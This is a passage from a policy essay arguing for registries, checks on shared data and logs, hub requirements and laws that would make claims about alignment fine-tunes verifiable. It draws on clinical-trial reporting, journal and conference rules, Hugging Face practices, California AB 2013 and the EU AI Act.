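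The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, US law requires many trials of drugs and medical devices to be registered within 21 days of the first participant's enrolment and to report summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date. Most of the registry's more than 500,000 entries fall outside these rules, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The entries outside the rules include early safety trials and studies that only observe patients. The raw share of entries without results would therefore exaggerate how often researchers break the law.

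The FDA, the US drug regulator, reported in 2026 that 29.6 percent of trials had no results, in a count that tried to include only trials that were very likely to be subject to the law and past their deadline. Lateness is also common. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* reports that among trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 2019 and 2022, only about half had results posted on time, and as many as 16 to 18 percent were registered late.

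The European Union has had a similar 12-month rule since 2022. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Bruckner describes the first 234 trials that had to post results in the new European registry. Of these, 116 had results posted on time, 20 had them posted late, and 98 (42 percent) had no substantive results. The sponsors (the companies and universities responsible for the trials) had also uploaded 47 "results" documents that left out the number of participants, some of the primary outcomes, or both. Bruckner concludes that regulators never looked inside the files. A registry of fine-tuning runs could fail in the same way if it accepted any file labeled as training data without checking the contents.

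### Reminders, warnings and fines

The FDA can send a sponsor a preliminary warning, then a formal notice, and then impose a fine. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters in October. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement table lists no fine against any of the first eight recipients. These numbers are small compared with the backlog, since the FDA sent reminders covering more than 3,000 trials on a single day in March 2026.

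Warnings seem to work when the FDA sends them. After 58 warnings between 2013 and April 2021, sponsors took a median of three weeks to post results, according to CenterWatch's *FDA should get far more aggressive about clinical trial reporting, study says*. In *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues (2024) put compliance after 57 warnings at over 90 percent. Most of these researchers worked for a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement. Neither figure has a comparison group, so some sponsors might have posted their results without a warning.

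Maruani and colleagues found a smaller effect in a randomised trial of ordinary email reminders to investigators about their duty to post results. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* reports that, six months later, 24 percent of trials in the reminded group had results posted, compared with 14 percent in the group that got no reminder. That is a useful gain for such a cheap measure, but 76 percent of the trials in the reminded group still had no results posted.

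Campaigners asked the FDA to send at least 250 warnings a year. The FDA (2024) refused, partly because its staff must read confidential documents to find out whether the law covers a trial. Compliance with a model registry would be easier to check, because each entry could contain a data hash and a release date, and on that date a program could check whether the file was public and matched the hash.

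European regulators have differed widely in how much they chase missing results. Belgium's regulator contacted the sponsors of 577 trials, and results for 45 percent of those trials then appeared, according to RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public*. After Denmark's regulator stepped up its contacts, results appeared for about 230 of some 300 trials. The campaign group TranspariMED complained that regulators in France, Italy, Spain and Sweden seemed to be doing little or nothing. Of 15 large sponsors with very weak reporting records, 12 were in France and Italy.

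Larger fines may matter less than this kind of follow-up. TranspariMED (2022) noted that regulators in seven EU countries can fine sponsors up to €250,000 over trials that began after January 2022, but Bruckner was still asking when the first fine would come. EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) instead describes email reminders, monitoring by country, and public counts of trials with results by the end of 2026.

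### What a registry of fine-tuning runs would record

No public registry appears to do all of this for alignment fine-tuning. A useful one would need only a few items, most of them filed before the training run that the developer intends to report:

| Item | When to file it | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the starting checkpoint | Before training | Measuring the improvement against the wrong parent |
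| Hash of the training data | Before training | Releasing a cleaned or enlarged dataset afterwards |
| Test prompts, system prompt, judge and scoring rule | Before training | Reporting only the tests that went well |
| Number of runs, and the rule for choosing one | Before training, with a final count afterwards | Presenting the luckiest run as typical |
| Release date for the data and code | Before training | Letting a promise lapse unnoticed |
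| Hash of the released weights | At release | Attaching the entry to a different model |

The first item would have prevented the confusion over which model Aegis started from. Publishing the test prompts early would let people train on them, so the developer could file a hash of the prompts and publish the prompts themselves with the results. For online DPO and reinforcement learning, the developer could file the prompts and the judge or reward program instead of a dataset.

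The number of runs matters because the best of many runs can score well by chance. Suppose a safety method has no effect, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of three points. The best of five runs will on average score about 3.5 points above the mean, and the best of 20 about 5.6 points. Both gaps are larger than the 3.3-point lead Aegis had over its parent. A reader who knew that the developer had trained 20 models would discount the result.

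A dishonest developer could still train 20 models privately, pick the best settings and seed, and only then register a plan. Clinical trials are harder to hide because patients, hospitals and ethics committees know about them, whereas a fine-tuning run on a rented GPU may have no witnesses. The registry could make this cheating less useful by assigning the seed after the developer files the plan. Once the data was public, outsiders could repeat the run with that seed.

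Outsiders who repeated the training couldn't expect to get the same weights. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, because small differences in the arithmetic build up over many updates. The hash of a checkpoint therefore identifies the file but doesn't show how it was made. Outsiders would have to compare their model's refusal rate with the released model's and decide whether the difference was larger than chance would explain.

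### Plans and run records in AI research

Researchers have already built or tried most of the parts separately. The closest thing to a form for registering the tests is the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. In Vaccaro's template, researchers give the exact checkpoint hash of an open-weight model, the full text of every prompt, the version of any judge model, and a rule for handling refusals. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment.

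Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The versions differed in details such as the model and the system prompt. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have reported only three models that agreed and called the finding robust. Someone testing a new safety fine-tune faces the same temptation, since trying another benchmark or system prompt takes very little effort.

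Vaccaro's template is for experiments on finished models, so it lacks fields for training data. Earlier pilots were also more general. According to *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), a workshop at NeurIPS 2020 reviewed experimental plans before any results existed, and Hofman and colleagues proposed a short template for predictive models in 2023. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI venues did not require preregistration and argues that they should, though it acknowledges that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful.

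Some teams have still set their plans for training experiments in advance. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) declared 430 combinations of settings before training and reports exactly one result for each. To add experiments, the team filed a new registration and left the original unchanged. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of pretraining, lists its failed predictions alongside the successful ones. Its researchers also trained models with three extra seeds and left them untested so they could check later predictions against unseen results.

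These plans are less convincing when the researchers keep the only record of the date. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), which studies a language model tuned on longevity research, gives a hash of its plan and says the team froze it on 26 October 2026. Readers can check a copy of the plan against the hash, but the timestamp is only in the team's private repository, so they have to trust the team about the date. An outside registry would supply an independent date at almost no cost.

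A registry can also record the runs themselves. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, describe K-Veritas, a working system with a public registry. It monitors a run and records hashes of the code, settings and printed output, along with the reported scores and the hardware activity. An independent service then signs the record, and changing one digit afterwards would invalidate the signature. K-Veritas also counts every run it monitors, including failed and interrupted ones.

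K-Veritas would catch a developer who ran an experiment five times under observation and reported one run as the only attempt. It wouldn't catch runs made outside the system, and a developer who tampered with the computer's operating system could feed it false readings. It also never reads the training data, which protects private datasets but means its record can't show which preference pairs the developer used.

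Other designs fill that gap. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a signed record with hashes of the data, the training settings, the code version and the start and end times, all tied to the hash of the finished model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a prototype platform that runs the training itself and signs a record of the inputs and outputs. This record is more trustworthy than a developer's own, but the developer has to upload the dataset to the platform, which a company that withholds data from everyone for competitive reasons might not accept.

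### Journal rules on statements, deposits and checks

Journals can require authors to say whether they will share data, require them to share it, or check that they did. In medicine, the first is much more common than the other two. *Questionable practices in data and code sharing policy in high-profile medical journal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) graded the policies of 931 leading journals. About 42 percent required a data-sharing statement, 13 percent required sharing, and 9 percent required both. Of the 85 journals that required both, 60 described no measures to ensure that the shared material was genuine and valid. More prestigious journals were more likely to require a statement, but no more likely to require sharing.

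Li and colleagues also read 3,191 papers from *The BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, all of which required a statement:

| What the paper said about data or code | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.7% |
| Available on request | 29.5% |
| Not available | 23.3% |
| Publicly available | 13.5% |

So even the requirement to include a statement often went unenforced. When authors said the material was public, Li and colleagues couldn't access it in 39 percent of cases. They also report that only 0.5 percent of all papers fully complied with their sharing statements, but that is a harsh measure of compliance, because most of the papers never said anything was public.

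Data are somewhat easier to obtain when a journal requires researchers to share them on request. Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018), in *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, studied 204 papers published in *Science* after it adopted such a rule in 2011. They obtained data or code for 44 percent and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26 percent. The 44 percent is much higher than the 7 percent for biomedical manuscripts that offered data on request, though the fields and the requests differed.

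The best before-and-after evidence for making data public comes from the psychology journal *Cognition*. In *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (2018), Hardwicke and colleagues compared articles from before and after the journal made open data mandatory, allowing for an upward trend that had begun before the rule. The share of articles stating that their data was available rose from 25 to 78 percent. Some of that data was incomplete or hard to understand, but the share of all articles with reusable data rose from about 6 to 49 percent. The researchers then tried to reproduce the results of 35 articles with reusable data and succeeded fully with 22, half of them only after the original authors helped.

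Code rules in ecology show a similar pattern. In *Code-sharing policies are associated with increased reproducibility potential of ecological findings*, Sánchez-Tójar, Bezine and colleagues compared 12 journals without a code policy with 14 that had one. In the first group, 4.8 percent of articles came with code, and the rate was 5.6 times higher in the second. Both data and code were available for 2.5 percent of articles in journals without a policy and about 21 percent in journals with one, so most articles published under a policy still lacked something needed to rerun the analysis. Some of the difference between the groups may again reflect authors' choice of journal.

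Code policies didn't improve the reporting of every detail. Articles in journals with a policy were more likely to leave out the version of the statistical software (50 percent, compared with 36 percent in journals without one). A rule for alignment papers would need to be specific. If it asks only for "data", an author could comply by linking to UltraFeedback without saying which version they used or which rows they removed.

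### Conference rules and artefact review

The main machine-learning conferences encourage authors to submit code but don't require it. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, NeurIPS and ICLR tell reviewers they are welcome to read submitted code but don't have to. ICML says it considers whether code is available, but it lets reviewers ignore the supplementary files. The database conference VLDB requires code. The security conference ASIACCS does too, but it accepts a valid excuse for not submitting it and had no process for evaluating the code in 2026.

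These rules would help less with alignment than with many other topics, because the missing item is often the data. Checklists have the same weakness as journal statements, because authors fill them in themselves. Openness was already increasing when the major conferences introduced checklists, and the trend changed little afterwards.

Some computing conferences also offer artefact review, in which volunteers examine the code and data behind a paper and award badges. The review is usually optional and comes after acceptance, so skipping it doesn't hurt a paper's chances of being accepted. Keita and Homan point out that the badges for working code show that it can produce results, but not that it produced the numbers in the paper. Reviewers of an alignment paper might find that the training script works on a small sample without seeing the full dataset.

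The evidence on artefact review is discouraging. Keita and Homan cite a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences over a decade. About 40 percent of the papers came with artefacts, and 44 percent of those artefacts ran, so roughly 18 percent of all the papers had working artefacts. Neither rate improved significantly after the conferences set up review committees. The reviews may still have helped the authors who volunteered, but too few may have taken part to change the overall rates.

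### Checking logs, results and repositories

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose lighter checks for ordinary review that don't require authors to release their training code. The first uses training logs, which most training software can record automatically. Authors would submit logs for their main experiments, including the dataset size, training settings, hardware use and how the model's errors fell during training, and reviewers would compare these with the paper.

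Reviewers can find some problems by checking the number of training steps in the logs. If a paper reports two passes through 10,000 preference pairs in batches of 32, training should take 625 steps. A log with 1,250 steps would mean the model was trained on twice as much data as the paper described, or the authors reported a setting wrongly. Logs could also help with causal claims. A reviewer could compare the logs for a run with safety examples and a run without them to see whether the second run was shorter or used different settings.

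The second check covers the reported scores. Authors would supply the model's outputs and the program that scored them, and one reviewer would rerun the program. In a small test with five experienced reviewers, a short script took about five minutes and a longer one between 45 minutes and an hour. For a refusal test, the reviewer could recount the refusals and read some of the answers to see whether the judge had labelled them sensibly. That would catch honest counting mistakes and some bad judging.

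Authors could forge the logs or the outputs, as Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge. K-Veritas or a similar system could make the logs harder to fake. If the weights are public, the reviewer could run a sample of the prompts through the model and compare its outputs with the submitted ones. But none of this would reveal mislabelled preference pairs or test questions in the training data, so these checks are more useful for checking claims about behaviour and comparing runs than for checking claims about what the data contained.

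The third and simplest check would require authors who promise software to provide a link by the deadline for the final version of the paper. Before the conference opened, a reviewer would confirm that the repository contained what the authors had promised. A program could do most of this. The check would catch empty repositories and "code coming soon" pages, but it wouldn't establish that the release was complete. It should also cover datasets, and the reviewer could compare the number of rows with the number in the paper.

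Authors could ask for an exemption, for example if they used private data, and reviewers would decide how much to trust the results without the material. This is reasonable for medical records, but it could become a loophole for alignment papers, because a company can call almost any training set private. Conferences could still require the logs, which seldom reveal the text of the data. No conference has adopted the full proposal. CVPR, a computer vision conference, introduced optional log uploads in 2026, but their purpose was to measure how much computing power authors used.

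### Models without a paper

The main objection to all these rules is that many models on public hubs have no paper. Nobody seems to have counted them, but a rough comparison suggests they are the great majority. If each of the 56,800 conference papers that Coakley and colleagues analysed had released one model on Hugging Face, those models would make up about 7 percent of the 760,460 there in July 2024. Some papers release several models and there are many other conferences, but these could hardly account for the rest.

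Conference rules would still help some of those uploaders indirectly, because people who fine-tune models at home often use methods and datasets from papers. For example, developers have trained more than 200 models on HH-RLHF, so a reviewer who had found the harmful answers it labels "harmless" before publication could have warned all of them. But a check on the original dataset can't show what an uploader later added or removed.

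A registry doesn't have this limitation, because an entry can refer to a model file instead of a paper. The signed record in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, for example, contains the hash of the file that a user downloads, so the user can check that the record belongs to that model even if someone has renamed it or copied it to another site. For a fine-tune with 500 examples, hashing the data, naming the parent checkpoint and writing down the planned tests might take an hour.

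Many uploaders would probably not file a registry entry unless someone asked them to. Vaccaro notes that one general registry for research plans now has more than 100,000 public entries, but journals increasingly encourage or favour preregistered studies. An uploader who isn't publishing a paper doesn't have that incentive, so the request would have to come from someone other than a journal.

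## Would requirements set by model hubs or by law do better?

Hugging Face could make many alignment claims easier to check with little effort, because it currently lets people publish a model without saying how they trained it. Requiring an answer about the training data, even if the answer is "not released", would be a good start. Laws have so far added less than this would. California's AB 2013 covers fine-tuning data and has no exemption for small developers, but it requires only a summary of the data. The EU's AI Act also requires a summary, but its threshold for fine-tuners is so high that almost none would have to write one.

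### What Hugging Face asks uploaders for

According to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, uploaders don't have to write a model card, though the company recommends filling in as many sections as possible. Its *Annotated Model Card Template* suggests one or two sentences on the training data, ideally with a link to a fuller description. The section on training procedure is optional. An uploader could follow this advice by writing "trained on 10,000 preference pairs from our staff" and still give outsiders nothing to examine.

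The metadata fields are more useful. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that uploaders can list the training datasets and the parent model. The hub then links to any listed datasets it hosts, and users can search for all models derived from a particular parent. But the examples identify datasets and parents only by repository name, without a version or hash, so a link leads to whatever the repository contains today. The page describes no field for the teacher model, the reward model or a reason for withholding data.

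Uploaders also get little reward for filling in these fields. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends both, but says a model rises in the site's Trending section when it gets more visits and likes.

The hub offers gated access to models and datasets, which makes people apply before they can download files. Hugging Face's *Gated models* says that approval is automatic by default, but owners can review each application. This would suit a developer willing to show preference pairs to researchers but not to everyone. However, the owner of a gated model can reject anyone, and can later block people without notice. If the same terms applied to a dataset, a critic who suspected mislabelled refusals would need permission from the developer they were criticising. The same problem arises when journal articles offer their data on request.

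Hugging Face is already stricter about test scores. Its *Evaluation Results* describes a system, still in development, in which a score can earn a "verified" badge if the test ran on the company's own computing service. Anyone can propose a score for someone else's model, and it appears with a "community" badge while the proposal is open. An entry can also include a hash that identifies the version of the test dataset. Outsiders could post refusal rates that contradict a model card, provided the hub recognises the refusal test as a benchmark.

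### From a required answer to refusal to host

Hugging Face could go further by small steps, each of which would leave a dishonest uploader some way around it:

| Requirement | What it would catch | Who bears the cost | How to comply emptily |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset field, with "not released" allowed | Silence about the training data | Uploaders, for a minute or so per model | Always answer "not released", or name a dataset and hide the edits |
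| Automatic link checks | Missing, private or misspelled datasets | The hub | Link to a repository with a few sample rows |
| A label for unmet promises | "Coming soon" notices that lapse | The hub, including staff time for disputes | Promise nothing, or post a sample on the due date |
| A badge or higher ranking for usable data | Models whose makers posted nothing to inspect | The hub, and uploaders with good reasons for privacy | Post a clean dataset and train on another |
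| Refusal to host models without data | Every model with no dataset attached | Uploaders, and users who lose models | Attach any dataset |

A required dataset field would probably give the most information for the least effort. Most of the derivatives that Han and Takahashi found had no documented dataset, and nobody knows how many of their makers deliberately withheld one. Hugging Face already distinguishes quantised copies from fine-tunes, so it could exempt the copies. It should also ask for the exact version of the dataset and of the parent model.

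People often fill in required fields carelessly. Some uploaders already put the name of a model in the dataset field. The hub could immediately reject these entries and any dataset name that doesn't exist on the site. Repeating the check every month would catch data that an uploader later deletes or makes private. A program could also compare the number of rows in the dataset with the number on the card, but it couldn't tell whether they were the right rows.

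A hub could label a promise to release data as broken only if the promise had a deadline, and "soon" doesn't set one. The hub could make uploaders choose a date, send them a reminder, and then show on the model's page that the date had passed. Reminders alone might help a little, as they did with clinical trials. Uploaders might respond by promising less, but a required dataset field would reduce that risk, because anyone who avoided a promise would have to answer "not released".

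A badge for data could accurately say "data posted" but not "data verified", because the hub can confirm that a dataset is reachable, has a licence and has a fixed version, but can't confirm that the uploader trained the model on it. Hugging Face could justify "data verified" by copying its approach to test scores and running the fine-tuning itself, as the AIBoMGen platform does. This should be optional because it would cost more for people who train at home on hardware they already own.

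Refusing to host models without data would have the worst side effects, and some uploaders would evade the rule. After Civitai, a site for image-generation models, banned models that recreate real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They used software to copy the models in batches and gave them names such as "LORA" and "Test model". Makers of alignment fine-tunes could also move to a more lenient site. But the milder requirements should drive away far fewer people, because uploaders can comply by typing "not released", whereas Civitai's users had no way to keep their models on the site.

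An archive site let people find the renamed copies by their file hashes, so a registry entry tied to a model's weights should survive the same kind of move.

Hugging Face also has trouble enforcing its existing rules. Its content policy bans sexual content created without explicit consent. A July 2026 letter to the company, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites tests of nine highly ranked image-editing apps on the site. Seven of them readily undressed a clothed woman in a photo. A company that misses such visible violations is unlikely to check preference pairs for wrong labels. Requirements that a program can verify are therefore more realistic than ones that need staff to judge a dataset's quality.

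### A card for ancestry and alignment

A dataset field wouldn't identify the teacher model or show which stages of training used the data. After reviewing 500 popular models, Chae and colleagues proposed a "safety card" that covers both. The developer names the parent model and its exact version, and says whether the new model was made by merging models or continuing pretraining. The developer also lists any other model that influenced the new one, for example by generating or judging training answers, and marks whether that influence affected abilities, style, refusals or safety norms. The developer can also estimate how much of the alignment data came from other models.

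The part on alignment lists seven kinds of training or safety measures, including supervised fine-tuning, preference training and human feedback. The developer marks the ones they used. If an AI model supplied feedback, the developer names the model and says at which stage they used it and whether people verified its judgments.

Readers could compare models much more easily if this information were in a standard place. The Aegis card would show the raw base checkpoint in the field for the parent's version. The maker of Sushi-Coder would have to say whether Claude wrote the training answers, so testers wouldn't have to guess from the name of a dataset. Under the template, makers of derivatives also shouldn't copy the parent's card word for word, and should repeat the safety tests after significant changes.

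But a developer could fill in every field on the card without releasing any preference pairs, and the card has no field for a hash of the dataset. For safety benchmarks, it accepts "upon request" as an answer to whether code and data are available, even though such offers often go unfulfilled. The fields for refusal tests cover the number of test prompts and the judge model but omit the system prompt. The card would help outsiders decide which control runs to try, but it wouldn't give them the data they need for those runs.

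Chae and colleagues discuss the objection that mandatory disclosure, such as privacy notices, often costs a lot and informs few people. They reply that model cards are for technically capable developers, not ordinary consumers, and that governments may impose heavier rules if voluntary ones fail. This reply is more convincing about whether readers can use the cards than about whether developers can fill them in. The template has nine parts with dozens of boxes, and someone who fine-tuned a model over a weekend may not know half of the answers. Chae and colleagues also warn against overloading the form, so it makes sense to start with the parent model, the teacher model and the dataset.

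They also accept that developers may report selectively, but argue that a misleading account is harder to sustain if the card, usage policy and licence must all agree. That seems optimistic for alignment data, because usage policies and licences rarely mention preference pairs and so would seldom contradict a false card. Their other suggestions, outside audits and checks by the hub, are more promising because they don't depend on the developer's account.

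A licence could give the model card some legal force. Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0, the most common licence among the 500 models, that replaces the copyright notice with a model card and adds a section on data. However, such licences rely on copyright, which they note may not protect model weights.

They concede that licensors would also struggle to detect violations and pursue them across borders. They would rely more on user reports, greater visibility for well-documented models, and removal of models repeatedly linked to misuse. Removal would rarely help with a false account of training, since a model with one may never be linked to documented misuse. Visibility is a better incentive because the hub can reduce it as soon as someone shows that the model card is wrong.

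### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 comes closest to legally requiring developers to describe alignment data. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post a summary of their training data on their websites before making a system publicly available to Californians. The statute's definition of training, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, includes fine-tuning. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) explains that the law also covers companies that fine-tune someone else's model.

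*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the statute has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. It applies when someone materially changes what a system does or how well it performs. A developer who advertises a large fall in bias, as Hartford does, would find it hard to argue that the change was immaterial. Many people who upload alignment fine-tunes to a hub may therefore owe a summary without knowing it.

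The summary must cover 12 topics. The most useful ones for checking an alignment claim are the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any cleaning or processing, and whether the developer used synthetic data. For Aegis, the uploader would presumably name Nvidia's dataset and mention the 500 examples. The topics don't expressly include the teacher model's name or the dataset's version, and the developer doesn't have to release any examples. An outsider could use a good summary to build similar data, but couldn't reproduce the original training.

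A summary can also be too general to show which preference data went into which model. OpenAI's summary groups the data used across its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data.

No penalty under AB 2013 appears to have been reported. The statute doesn't set one, and a legislative analysis identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as a likely route for enforcement. The California Department of Justice has asked for money to monitor compliance. It served a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026, but the department's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an investigation into incidents involving the company's operations and models, which is not evidence of action over a training summary.

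The main court case so far is a challenge to AB 2013 by xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. xAI argues that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protections, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). It also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak about how it builds Grok. California replies that the required summaries are factual product information, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

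A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. The appeals court heard oral argument in xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. As of 28 November the court had not published a decision, and the law remained in effect. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state on the grounds that large developers otherwise control what the public can learn about their systems.

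Lawfare expects the case to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws. If requiring a general summary can raise a serious constitutional dispute, requiring developers to publish their preference pairs would probably raise a harder one. Hugging Face has more freedom to require disclosure, because the First Amendment restricts governments and not a private company's hosting terms.

California's SB 53 is less relevant to fine-tuning data. Chae and colleagues explain that it requires large frontier developers to publish a protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Large frontier developers are companies with annual revenues above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most open-weight models are well below that compute threshold, and a risk protocol wouldn't show outsiders what was in an alignment dataset.

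### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. One duty is to give technical documentation to companies that build on a model. Chae and colleagues note that this duty generally doesn't apply to models under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

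Article 53 of the Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the content used for training, and open-source developers are not exempt. The European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, covers all stages of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. But developers only have to describe their sources in general terms and name the main public datasets. They don't have to publish the data, so a private set of preference pairs might get no more than a short description.

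Most fine-tuners don't have to write even that. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. For a given model, computation is roughly proportional to the amount of text processed. The pretraining mix for Olmo 3 has about 6 trillion tokens, so a fine-tuner would have to train on about 2 trillion to reach that threshold. A set of 500 examples, like the one for Aegis, would probably contain fewer than a million tokens.

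The EU summaries could still help by giving even a general account of the alignment data behind the parents of these fine-tunes, such as Llama or Qwen models. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act mainly concerned the rules for high-risk systems.

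### The case against compulsion

Forcing developers to publish every alignment dataset would sometimes cause harm, because safety training can include dangerous instructions or private conversations. Some developers might leave out their best examples to avoid releasing them, or go back to old public datasets such as HH-RLHF despite their wrong labels. Letting uploaders answer "not released" avoids these problems, especially if they also have to choose a reason. The hub couldn't verify the reason, but readers could judge whether it was plausible. For example, they could reasonably doubt that a dataset for teaching a model to be polite was withheld because of "dangerous content".

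Another objection is the work that disclosure would require. In June 2026, California's legislators were considering AB 412, a bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that this information often doesn't exist and that developers can't realistically obtain it. This objection is reasonable for billions of web pages but weaker for a fixed set of alignment examples. Even then, a developer who used a teacher model's answers couldn't say which works the teacher had learned from.

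Small uploaders have less time and no legal department, so a long form would burden them most. But exempting all individuals would leave a large gap in coverage. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads within a year of each model's creation and found that models from users with no known affiliation had the largest share, 38.7 percent, followed by those from American developers with 27.5 percent.

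A cut-off based on downloads would work better. Longpre and colleagues excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads from their main sample, which removed about 55 percent of the 1.88 million models on the hub but only 2.4 percent of the downloads. Hugging Face could require the dataset field for every model and ask for the parent model's exact version, the teacher model and the test details only when a model passes 200 downloads.

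Strict rules can also lead developers to withdraw a model instead of describing its data. Hugging Face lets owners of gated models block users in the EU, a setting it offers for models whose terms prohibit distribution there. A developer who didn't want to publish a training summary could use the same setting. Outsiders in the EU would then have neither the summary nor the weights, so they couldn't even test how often the model refuses requests.
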